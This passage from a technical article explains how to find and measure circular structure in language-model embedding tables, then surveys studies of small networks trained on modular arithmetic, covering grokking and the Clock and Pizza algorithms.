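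To plot the circle, we turn c_f and s_f into two perpendicular unit vectors and take the dot product of each with every centred row. This method is supervised because it uses the order of the tokens to help choose the plane, whereas PCA is unsupervised. If the rows form a perfect circle and nothing else, both methods give the same plane. The supervised plot also has a fixed rotation, with the first token at angle zero, which makes models easier to compare. The circle isolation experiment also projects the embedding matrix onto such a plane, keeps only that part, and then runs the model.

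The disadvantage is that the supervised route also finds the circles that, as Ding and colleagues pointed out, even random vectors contain. Take twelve unrelated tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and number them in any order. At frequency 1, the first coordinate of token j is proportional to

Σ_k cos(30k°) (x_j · x_k).

Every dot product in this sum is zero except that of token j with itself, which leaves cos(30j°). The sum for the second coordinate likewise leaves sin(30j°). The twelve tokens therefore form a perfect circle of radius 0.41, in whatever order one chose. The plot looks flawless, and one can tell only from the power that the embeddings have no circular structure, because the share is 18.2% at each frequency from 1 to 5.

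PCA avoids this problem but shows only the directions with the most variance, so the two methods work best together. A circle is convincing when its points appear in the right order in an unsupervised PCA plot and the DFT confirms that the variance in that plane comes from a single frequency.

### Step 5: Measure the circle

It is too easy to see a ring in a plot of seven or twelve points, particularly when the labels are in order. Storan and colleagues quantify the two circles in their month embeddings rather than judging them by eye. Their embeddings come from co-occurrence counts, not a language model's weights, but the same measures apply to rows of W_E or W_U.

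| Frequency | Eigenvalues of the pair | Smaller divided by larger | Purity of each component | Median step per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 and 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.99 and 0.86 | 31° (ideal: 30°) |
| 2 | 0.88 and 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.92 and 0.88 | 66° (ideal: 60°) |

For a perfect circle, the two eigenvalues are equal. A ratio of 0.73 corresponds to an oval 86% as wide as it is long, because lengths on the plot are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. The gap to the next pair also matters, but here the second eigenvalue (1.59) is only slightly closer to the first (2.17) than to the third (0.88). The eigenvalues alone therefore don't clearly show that the first two components form a pair, and the components' purity is better evidence.

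Purity is the share of a component's variance that lies at a single frequency. An exact sine or cosine wave has a purity of 1, while a random component over twelve tokens averages about 0.17. The month components are therefore close to pure waves, even though the first pair is visibly unequal.

Storan and colleagues also estimated how much the eigenvalues depend on the particular text. They cut the corpus into 40 segments, drew 40 at random with replacement, recomputed the eigenvalues, and repeated this 300 times. Resampling takes little compute for embeddings built from counts, but for a language model it would require retraining the model each time. Other training runs or related models are the most practical substitute.

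The spread of the radius is the standard deviation of the tokens' distances from the centre, divided by their mean distance. It is zero for a circle and about 0.52 for points drawn from a round two-dimensional Gaussian. It does not depend on the tokens' order around the circle. After a Fourier projection it is weak evidence of circular structure, since the twelve unrelated tokens above would also have a spread of zero.

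Angular error does take the order into account. Researchers compute it by rotating the plot, and reflecting it if necessary, to fit the ideal positions as well as possible (orthogonal Procrustes alignment), then comparing each token's direction with its ideal one. Across the first four components, the months in the study by Storan and colleagues had an average cosine of 0.96 with their predicted positions. For 500 random shuffles of the month labels, the average was 0.35, and 95% of the shuffles scored below 0.53. Shuffled labels score well above zero because the alignment finds the best fit for them as well.

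Besides testing the order of the tokens by shuffling, one can test the choice of tokens by comparing them with random sets of the same size. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in each of its classes of numbers. Random sets needed substantially more, so the small number of components was not just a result of having few tokens.

The most demanding check is to test the plane on tokens that weren't used to choose it. This involves leaving out one month, computing the mean and the Fourier plane from the other eleven, and projecting the missing month onto that plane. If the twelve vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, the missing month lands exactly in the centre, so it has no angle. In the earlier example, where each month is similar only to its two neighbours, it lands in exactly the right direction, but 0.37 from the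 centre instead of 0.56. Repeating this for every token gives an average angular error for held-out tokens. A small error shows that the circle isn't an artefact of fitting, but the circle may still reflect only similarity between neighbours, as it does in the example.

A thousand number tokens are enough to train a linear probe on some and test it on the rest. Fu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a number's remainder, for example after division by 10. They tested each one on held-out numbers, using ten splits of the data and three random seeds. They report Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100% for perfect classification. Their probes predict classes rather than angles, so success shows that the remainders are separable but not that they lie on a circle. Probes can also fail where the Fourier spike is large, if numbers with the same remainder differ too much in other respects.

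### A test for loops that needs no plane

Persistent homology is a topological method for finding loops in the full space. *The Shape of Word Embeddings* (2024), which applies it to 300-dimensional word vectors, explains the idea with points in a plane. Discs centred on the points all grow at the same rate. If the points lie on a circle, neighbouring discs eventually touch and enclose a hole, which disappears when the discs are large enough to fill it. The method records the radii at which the hole appears and disappears. For twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, these are 0.26 and 1. A long interval between the two radii is evidence of a real loop, and moving the points slightly changes the result only slightly.

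In many dimensions, software usually works from the distances between points. It joins every pair within some threshold distance and fills in each triangle whose three corners are joined. In the month example, neighbours are 1 apart and all other pairs are 1.41 apart. The loop appears at a threshold of 1, when each month joins its neighbours, and vanishes at 1.41, when all the months join each other. Twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length are all the same distance apart, so they all join at once. Persistent homology correctly finds no loop in this case, although the Fourier projection showed a circle.

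The method detects any closed loop, however bent, so it does not show that the loop is round or flat. It also does not use the labels, so one still has to check that the tokens are in the right order around the loop. With only seven weekdays, a short-lived loop can easily arise by chance.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, used persistent homology on networks that add modulo 59. They studied neurons and logits rather than embeddings, which gave them 3,481 points, one for each pair of inputs, instead of 59. They first grouped the neurons by frequency, since several circles at once form a more complicated shape. Then they counted the holes in each group. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus, the surface of a doughnut, has two loops and an enclosed cavity. Some of the logits came out as discs. In every such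 case that the researchers checked by hand, the method had missed a hole of small radius, so failing to find a loop is weaker evidence than finding one.

### Step 6: Compare the planes in W_E and W_U

An untied model may have a circle of weekdays in both W_E and W_U. To check whether the two circles lie in the same plane, we can form a d-by-2 matrix A whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the plane in W_E, and a matrix B built the same way from W_U after folding in γ. The singular values of the 2-by-2 matrix AᵀB are the cosines of the two principal angles between the planes. Both cosines are 1 if the planes coincide and 0 if they are completely perpendicular. For two unrelated planes in 4,096 dimensions, the cosines are typically around 0.02, so even a value of 0.3 would be notable.

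*Multiplication Beyond Groups* used principal angles to compare number embeddings with the weights one attention head uses to write its output. For the numbers with an inverse modulo 165, the cosines stayed above 0.8 for eight directions and then fell sharply. The network has only 128 dimensions, and larger subspaces are much more likely than planes to be close by chance, so a cosine of 0.8 is less impressive here than it would be for two planes in a large model.

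Two circles can be related even if they lie in perpendicular planes. In untied models, a token's embedding and unembedding are often almost perpendicular anyway, and the layers in between can map one plane to the other. The arrangement of the tokens is therefore worth comparing separately, by aligning one plot with the other and measuring the distances that remain, which can be zero even when the planes are perpendicular.

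If the planes coincide, the rotation of one circle relative to the other is meaningful, even though the rotation of either plot on its own is not. The residual stream carries each embedding directly to the unembedding, along with whatever the layers add. If each day's embedding points in the same direction as the next day's unembedding, as when Monday's embedding aligns with Tuesday's unembedding, this direct path raises the next day's score.

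### What to report with a plot

A reader needs the following information to judge or reproduce a published circle:

- the model, the matrix, whether the model ties its embeddings and whether the rows include γ
- the exact tokens, with their spaces and capitals, and any that the researchers left out
- the centring and scaling of the rows
- the components on the axes, their explained variance, that of the next few components and the number of planes examined
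- the frequency of the circle, its share of the power and whether the order of the tokens helped to choose the plane
- the angular error for held-out tokens, alongside the same figure for shuffled labels.

Publishing the table of dot products between the prepared rows would also help, because readers could then recompute the PCA plot, the Fourier shares, the held-out errors and the persistent homology without downloading the model. For twelve months, the table has only 78 distinct numbers.

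## Circles in networks trained on modular arithmetic

Researchers look for circles in embedding tables largely because of work on small networks trained on modular arithmetic. Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12, just as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Each number from 0 to p − 1 is a separate token, with nothing to indicate its size or order. Researchers train the network on some of the p² possible sums and test it on the rest.

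In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind and found that a network could memorise its training examples long before it learned the rule. In their main example, division modulo 97, a network trained on half of the table answered almost all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the rest. They called this late and often sudden generalisation "grokking".

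### The first plots

Power and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot the rows of the output layer, W_U, of a two-layer transformer that had learned addition. t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but does not preserve larger distances. Lines joining each number to the number 8 greater formed a ring. If this ring reflects a single circle, its frequency is 12, because eight steps of 12/97 of a turn make 96/97, one place short of a full turn. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay, which continually shrinks all the weights towards zero. Since t-SNE can bend and stretch the data, the plot is evidence of a loop but not of a flat, round circle.

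Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, applied PCA to the input embeddings of a transformer at several stages of training on modular addition. In the first two components, the embeddings had no clear order at the start of training but formed a circle by the time the network generalised. They also built a simpler model that adds the two numbers' vectors and passes the sum to a small network. Its embeddings were two-dimensional, so they could be plotted without PCA, and with modulus 11 they also formed a circle.

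*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* used the Fourier transform instead of PCA. Its main network is a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the sums. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were appreciably strong in W_E, and the later parts of the network significantly used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The sixth shows that even a simple network can store a frequency in its embeddings and hardly use it.

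In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) studied a two-layer network with no separate embedding matrix. Each number enters as a list of zeros with a single 1, which selects one column of the first layer's weights, so those columns serve as embeddings. Gromov derived a formula for weights that add modulo p, made of cosine waves at every frequency, and found that training modulo 97 produced very similar waves. There are 48 frequencies when p is 97, so a plot of two principal components would miss nearly all of the structure. Gromov plotted the Fourier transform of the network's score for a single answer, 6, over all pairs of inputs, and did not use PCA.

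### How angles can do addition

A network can add modulo p by treating numbers as angles. Choose a frequency f and let ω = 2πf/p, so that the number a corresponds to the angle ωa. Angles wrap round after a full turn, which takes care of the remainder. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* describes the computation in three steps:

1. W_E supplies the coordinates cos(ωa) and sin(ωa) for the first number, and cos(ωb) and sin(ωb) for the second.
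2. The attention and feed-forward parts combine them into the coordinates of the summed angle:
 cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)
 sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb).
3. The output weights for each candidate answer c contain cos(ωc) and sin(ωc). Their dot product with the result of step 2 is cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c equals a + b modulo p.

Researchers now call this the Clock algorithm, to distinguish it from another algorithm, "Pizza", that also starts from circular embeddings.

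For example, in addition modulo 12 at frequency 1, each increase of 1 adds 30 degrees to the angle. The embedding of 9 is at 270 degrees, with coordinates (0, −1), and the embedding of 5 is at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). For 9 + 5, step 2 gives a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87, which are the coordinates of 60 degrees, the angle for 2. In step 3, the candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

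Both matrices should therefore contain circles. The network combines the sines and cosines of the inputs, and W_E is the natural place to store them. The logits come from dot products with the rows of W_U, so those rows must contain the sine and cosine of every candidate answer.

Step 2 is the hard part, because it requires multiplying a function of a by a function of b. Gromov's network does this by squaring. A hidden unit adds cos(ωa + φ₁) and cos(ωb + φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed angles belonging to that unit, and squares the total. The square contains the product

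2 cos(ωa + φ₁) cos(ωb + φ₂) = cos(ω(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(ω(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

The unit's output weights are a wave with the angle φ₁ + φ₂, which picks out the term in a + b. The unwanted terms have different angles in different units and largely cancel across many units. Two of the transformer's four attention heads help with the multiplication, since an attention head multiplies a weight that depends on one number by a vector that depends on the other.

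The transformer's weights and activations fit the three steps closely. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* multiplied W_U by the output weights of the feed-forward part, which gives the direct effect of each hidden unit on each logit. Five sine waves and five cosine waves reproduced this product with an error below 0.55%. W_U must therefore contain the five circles, although it could also have components in directions that the feed-forward part never writes to. Removing the ten directions corresponding to these waves from the hidden units' activations made the network do worse than uniform guessing. Removing everything else halved its test loss. This is direct evidence that, in this network, the circles take part in the computation.

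The same trigonometry also appears outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model groks modular addition on images and combines periodic features using the same identities.

### Why several frequencies, and why different ones each time

One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but only narrowly. In the example modulo 12, the correct answer beats its neighbours by 0.13. Adding a second circle at frequency 5 widens the gap considerably:

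| Distance from the correct answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score from frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The two waves agree at the correct answer and mostly disagree near it, so the closest competitor now trails by 1.

The problem is more serious with 113 numbers. At frequency 14, a candidate 8 away from the correct answer scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to almost exactly one full turn. To give the correct answer a logit 10 higher than this candidate's, a network with only that circle would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together easily distinguish it from the correct answer. If all five of the transformer's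 frequencies counted equally, the highest-scoring wrong answer would be 16 away, with a total of 2.59 out of a possible 5, and multiplying by about 4 would be enough. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it favors several modest circles over one very large one.

It is less clear why the number of frequencies differs so much between studies. Four transformers that differed from the main one only in random seed had three or four key frequencies each, whereas Gromov's networks used every frequency. The studies differ in architecture, loss function and regularisation, any of which could matter.

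The particular frequencies also changed with the seed. One of the four transformers used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Modular addition gives no reason to prefer any of these. If p is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero m keeps all the sums correct, because ma + mb = m(a + b). But a circle of frequency f in the new labels has frequency mf in the old ones. The tokens are arbitrary symbols to the network, so the two labellings are equivalent for training. The frequencies must therefore depend on the random starting weights or the random selection of training sums. As Ding and colleagues observed, random embeddings already contain a circle of every frequency, and small differences in the circles' initial strength may be enough to determine which ones grow.

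When the modulus is composite, the frequencies are not all interchangeable. Modulo 12, for example, a network that used only frequency 2 could not distinguish 2 from 8.

### Multiplication needs a different order

Power and colleagues pointed out that multiplication modulo a prime p, leaving out zero, is the same task as addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers renamed. The new names are discrete logarithms. For every prime there is a base g whose powers run through all the nonzero numbers, and the discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent that produces it. Modulo 13, the powers of 2 are

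1, 2, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 11, 9, 5, 10, 7,

after which they return to 1. The logarithm of 5 is therefore 9 and the logarithm of 6 is 5. To multiply 5 by 6, add the logarithms modulo 12, which gives 2 as before, and look up the number with logarithm 2. It is 4, and 5 × 6 = 30 does leave remainder 4. A network can thus multiply with the Clock algorithm if it arranges the numbers round its circles by their logarithms.

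Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113, keeping the architecture and training settings of *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. With the rows of W_E in numerical order, its Fourier spectrum was almost flat. Earlier studies had seen similar spectra and concluded that networks need all frequencies for multiplication. When Nguyen reordered the rows by their discrete logarithms to base 3, four peaks appeared, at frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a single one dominates, rose from 0.07 to 0.58. Of the 512 hidden units, 496 had more than 85% of their Fourier power at one frequency in the new order, and none did in numerical order.

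The task itself dictates this row order, so the pattern is not the result of reordering rows until one appeared. Only the base can be chosen freely, and changing it swaps frequencies without creating or removing peaks. Nguyen also found between four and seven key frequencies for each of ten primes from 59 to 113. For modulus 113, about 80% of random seeds led to the same mechanism.

PCA ignores the order of the rows, so its plots can show a circle for either addition or multiplication. For multiplication, the labels around the circle look scrambled until one knows the numbers' discrete logarithms. *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) reports circles in the first two principal components of the embeddings for both operations. For addition, the angle from each number to the next was also roughly constant.

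*Learning to grok* (2024) examined the embeddings of transformers trained on various modular arithmetic tasks. In two-layer models, PCA separated the numbers with even logarithms from those with odd ones, and each group formed its own circle. Embeddings that combine an ordinary circle with a wave alternating between even and odd logarithms would produce this pattern. Nguyen's network has such a wave, because its frequency 56 is half of 112. The researchers found no similar structure in the embeddings of a four-layer model. Deeper networks may build the needed representation after the embedding, in which case the absence of a circle from W_E is only weak evidence about the later layers.

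Logarithms do not work for the whole multiplication table when the modulus is not prime. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12, so multiplication by 3 gives the same result for different numbers and cannot be undone. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* studied this problem with modulus 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11, and sorted the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Within each class, multiplication can be undone, and exponents can again describe the numbers. For the 80 numbers that share no factor with 165, the exponents form three cycles, of lengths 2, 4 and 10, so this class has the shape of several combined circles.

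After the researchers reordered the rows of W_E within each class, a few frequencies held most of the power. In the class of 80 numbers, eight of the 79 available frequencies held 97.0%. In the class of eight numbers, four frequencies held 99.1%, which is less impressive because only seven were available. Waves built from the same frequencies explained 71% to 99% of the variance in the logits within a class, with the poorest fit in the largest class. The researchers treat their PCA plots of W_E as qualitative only. They describe all their evidence as correlational because they did not remove any of these components to see whether the network still worked.

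### Why training produces circles

A network that has memorised its training sums already answers them correctly, so training error alone can't explain why it goes on to form circles. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* followed its main network through training and found that it memorised the sums during about the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000, the Fourier components of its eventual general solution became steadily more effective, while accuracy on new sums stayed low. Weight decay then removed the memorised solution, which made W_E much sparser in its frequencies and let the test loss drop. A circle that seems to appear suddenly in a plot may therefore have been growing for a long time, hidden by other components.

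The same paper's networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation, but Gromov's grokked without any, although regularisation sped the process up. Explicit weight decay is therefore not always essential, but it is central to the more detailed theories of circle formation.

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, argues that after memorisation the network minimises the size of its weights while keeping its training answers correct. In a two-weight example, the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained only on 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights first move close to (0, 2), which fits the training example but would give 3 + 5 = 10. Weight decay then moves them along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to the point closest to the origin, (1, 1), which gives the correct sum for any two numbers. Musat proves that training approximately follows such a path when weight decay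 is very weak, the network is large enough to memorise all its training data, and the loss is squared error.

For two-layer networks, Musat derives an equation for how the embeddings alone should move, assuming the second layer always adjusts to them instantly. Nothing in the equation specifies circles, but they formed in a simulation of addition modulo 37. The training error was zero throughout, while accuracy on new sums stayed at chance for 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000. By the end, the sine and cosine vectors of each frequency were about equally long and perpendicular, as a circle requires. The circles of different frequencies lay in perpendicular planes and were about the same size, so PCA may mix them.

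Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) propose in *Beyond Neural Collapse* that circles form in the output weights first and that the embeddings follow. The training signal reaches the hidden layer only through the output weights. Once these lie in a single plane, the signal can push the embeddings only within a corresponding plane, and weight decay shrinks any part of the embeddings outside it. The paper also shows that, in a simplified version of the problem, the best arrangement within the plane is a circle of equally spaced numbers. PCA plots of the paper's network, which adds modulo 97, show circles in both the embeddings and the output weights.

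Tan and colleagues also explain why the output weights would settle in a plane, when 97 vectors could be much further apart in 96 dimensions. They compare arrangements by the sum of the singular values, which weight decay penalises when a matrix is the product of two layers. This sum is 13.9 for the circle and 96.5 for the most widely separated arrangement, while the circle's training loss is only 0.24 higher. However, that comparison assumes such small logits that the correct answer gets a probability of just 2.2% on the circle and 2.8% in the wider arrangement. A trained network gives the correct answer a far higher probability, and at larger logits, crowding 97 numbers onto one circle raises the loss much more. The theory also assumes a single plane. This fits their own network, but it doesn't explain why the transformer that adds modulo 113 ends up with five circles.

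## One circle, several possible algorithms

A circle in W_E is necessary but not sufficient for the Clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers to add modulo 59 and found circles in the embeddings of both, but concluded that the networks add in different ways. A later study of the same networks disputes that conclusion, though it agrees that both have circular embeddings.

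### Two networks with similar embeddings

Both networks have one layer and embeddings of length 128, and both learned from 80% of the 3,481 possible sums. They differ only in their attention. Model B has ordinary attention, so the weight on each number can depend on the numbers themselves. In Model A, the researchers fixed every attention weight at 1. Model A's feed-forward part therefore receives only a direct copy of the second number's embedding and the sum of the two embeddings multiplied by a fixed matrix.

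In both networks, the first two principal components of W_E show the 59 numbers on a circle, and later pairs show more circles. The first four components are almost pure waves in both, with an average purity of about 99.8%, so a PCA plot doesn't indicate that the networks might work differently.

The Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and Zhong and colleagues attribute this step to attention. Model A's attention can't do this multiplication because its attention weights are the same for every input.

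### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues propose that Model A uses the midpoint between the two embeddings. With ω = 2πf/p as before, the numbers a and b lie at angles ωa and ωb on a circle of radius 1. The standard formulas for adding two cosines or two sines give the midpoint as

½(cos ωa + cos ωb, sin ωa + sin ωb) = cos(ω(a − b)/2) · (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2)).

The vector on the right points at half the summed angle. The number in front of it depends only on the difference between a and b and determines how far the midpoint is from the centre. If this number is negative, the midpoint falls on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same answer therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and each of the p answers has its own line. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name "Pizza".

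Modulo 12 at frequency 1, for example, these pairs all add up to 2:

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Distance of midpoint from centre | Angle of midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° and 30° | 1 | 30° |
| 11 + 3 | 330° and 90° | 0.5 | 30° |
| 8 + 6 | 240° and 180° | 0.87 | 210° |
| 9 + 5 | 270° and 150° | 0.5 | 210° |
| 10 + 4 | 300° and 120° | 0 | None |

Doubling the angle of the midpoint gives the angle of the answer, whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. Twice 30 degrees is 60 degrees, the angle for 2, and twice 210 degrees is 60 degrees plus a full turn.

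A network can double an angle using only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. These units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, so two of them together can compute |x|. If the midpoint is at angle t and distance r from the centre, its coordinates are r cos t and r sin t, and

r(|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ r cos 2t,

with an error of at most 0.17r. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives approximately r sin 2t. For 9 + 5, the two results are 0.18 and 0.35. They point at 63 degrees, and the closest of the twelve answers is 2, at 60 degrees.

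Trained networks combine many more units, which improves the approximation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers with constant attention and the same modulus, 59. Each hidden unit's input contains a wave shifted by the unit's own angle φ, and its output weights form a wave shifted by 2φ. The units' angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up their outputs is like adding thin rectangles to estimate the area under a curve. The exact area is proportional to cos(ω(a + b − c)), where c is the candidate answer. In the paper's main network, the estimate was off by 3% to 5%. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same doubled angles in a network without attention that adds modulo 23.

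The last step is the same as in the Clock algorithm, a dot product with the sine and cosine of each candidate. The logits for one circle are therefore

Clock: cos(ω(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it doesn't depend on how the network doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues prove that any linear combination of the sines and cosines of two angles that stays the same when the angles are swapped equals the cosine of half their difference times some function of their sum. They therefore identify the Pizza algorithm by this factor rather than by a particular arrangement of hidden units.

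The factor also shows where the algorithm fails. When two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, whatever the answer. Modulo 12, the pairs in 10 + 4 = 2 and 9 + 3 = 0 both have this midpoint, so the algorithm can't distinguish these sums with only one circle.

With modulus 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 15 (the paper lists the last as 44, its mirror image). At frequency 17, numbers 26 apart have a factor of 0.03. On the other two circles, the same pairs have factors of 0.53 and 0.34, so a network with several circles can still add them correctly.

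### Circle isolation

To test what each circle contributes, Zhong and colleagues replaced W_E with its projection onto two principal components and ran the rest of the network unchanged. Unlike a plot, this experiment, which they call circle isolation, shows which answers the network still gets right when only one circle is left.

With one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of all sums correctly, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With the first six components, which contain three circles, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B reached 100%. Elsewhere, the paper reports 99.7% for Model A's three main circles. This figure may be higher because that test removed only the other circles and left the rest of W_E in place.

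Zhong and colleagues then compared the two formulas with all 205,379 of Model A's logits after isolation. On each of the three circles, the Pizza formula explained 99.2% or 99.3% of the variance, and the Clock formula explained between 75.4% and 75.6%. Because the formulas share a factor, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even if the logits followed the Pizza formula exactly. The Pizza formula's near-perfect fit is therefore much more informative than the Clock formula's partial fit.

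The result of this comparison depends on isolation. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the logits of a complete network with constant attention and found the reverse, with an R² of 0.98 for the Clock formula and 0.86 for the Pizza formula. The network's main frequencies still follow the Pizza formula, but most hidden units also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and these weak responses compensate for the failure at opposite points.

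The example modulo 12 shows how this works. At frequency 2, the numbers 10 and 4 are both at 240 degrees, so their midpoint is there too. Reversing its direction gives 60 degrees, which is the angle for 2 on the original circle. For 9 and 3, the midpoint is at 180 degrees, and reversing it gives 0 degrees, the angle for 0. In general, the doubled frequency adds

−cos(ω(a − b)) cos(ω(a + b − c))

to the logits. This term is largest where the Pizza factor vanishes. At the right strength, it keeps the combined factor between 0.42 and 0.72, instead of letting it range from 0 to 1.

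Zhong and colleagues had already found these additional circles in Model A's W_E, one for each of the three main circles, and named them "accompanying pizzas". The network reached only 16.7% accuracy with these circles alone, and removing them lowered its full accuracy from 100% to 99.7%. They therefore affect the size of the logits more than which answer gets the highest logit. In another network with constant attention, removing such a circle early in training lowered accuracy slightly more, by 1.8 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the circles form to correct errors and become less important as weight decay prunes the network.

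### Two measures for telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues also defined two measures that can classify a network automatically.

Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over a sample of inputs and candidate answers. If a network only adds the embeddings, a small change to either one has the same effect on the logit, and the measure is close to 100%. It was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B. Model A's score largely follows from its design, since constant attention forces the network to add the embeddings. Model B's low score is more informative because it rules out simple addition.

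Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by their spread among all pairs. It is close to 0 when the difference determines most of the variation, as in the Pizza formula. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

The researchers then trained many networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention. Those with mostly constant attention tended to have Pizza-like scores and those with mostly ordinary attention Clock-like scores, with a fairly sharp transition between them. In wider networks, the transition required a larger share of ordinary attention. One network of width 1,024 had Pizza-like scores even with fully ordinary attention: 0.995 for gradient symmetricity and 0.156 for distance irrelevance. Knowing the architecture is therefore not enough to predict the scores. A network with ordinary attention also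 showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training, which gradually faded.

### The case that both networks do the same thing

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Models A and B and examined the inputs to their hidden units, before the ReLU. They ran PCA separately on each group of units with the same frequency, using one point for each pair of numbers.

If attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock algorithm, all pairs with the same answer would share a point, and the 59 points would form a ring. If attention had only added the vectors, the points would fill a disc. The researchers plotted one group from each network, at frequency 17 in Model A and frequency 21 in Model B. In both, two components explained more than 99% of the variance and the points filled a disc. The hidden units in both networks were also most active when a and b were close together on the circle, which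 Zhong and colleagues had considered characteristic of the Pizza algorithm.

The disc follows from the form of the units' inputs. In an earlier study of many networks, McCracken and colleagues found that the input to almost every hidden unit in the first layer had nearly the same form as in Gromov's network:

cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ).

If the two fixed angles φ and ψ are equal in every unit, this becomes

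cos φ (cos ωa + cos ωb) − sin φ (sin ωa + sin ωb).

Every unit in the group then depends on the same two numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. If φ and ψ vary independently, the group depends on four numbers (the sine and cosine of each angle), and the points form a torus. Neither case produces a ring. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

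To check that the two networks were typical, they trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most. With both kinds of attention, these pairs lay mostly on or near the line a = b, as they should if φ and ψ are equal. The maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions, was about 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, and 0.17 to 0.20 between each of them and a network that takes the embeddings side by side instead of their sum. The difference between the transformers was small but statistically significant.

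A network built for another purpose also supports their view. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention to add numbers modulo 59, some of them stored in variables. The vector entering its last feed-forward part was almost parallel to the sum of the two numbers' embeddings, transformed by the attention layer's fixed linear map. When that part received only this sum, the network gave the right answer for 99.94% of pairs. However, attention in this network must first find the values of the variables, so it may be less able to contribute to the addition than it is in Model B.

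### What the evidence establishes

Zhong and colleagues' evidence is strongest for Model A. Its logits on a single circle fit the Pizza formula almost perfectly, and its errors occur where the formula predicts. They show that Model B behaves differently, but not that its attention adds the angles before the feed-forward part. The disc that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found is good evidence that attention mostly doesn't do this.

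The claim that the two networks are the same is harder to accept. The two kinds of transformer differed by 0.78 in gradient symmetricity, although individual networks overlapped. The disc also doesn't explain why Model B's accuracy doesn't drop for nearly opposite numbers when only one circle is left.

One possible explanation is that a small part of the hidden units' input depends directly on a + b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a few units with such a component, but only in the transformers with ordinary attention, where they describe attention as a weak extra nonlinearity. A component with 1% of the variance is about a tenth as large as the typical input, while the disc's contribution shrinks to about 4% of its typical size for the most nearly opposite pairs. The small component could therefore determine the answer for those pairs without noticeably changing the PCA plot. Nobody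 seems to have tested this in Model B.

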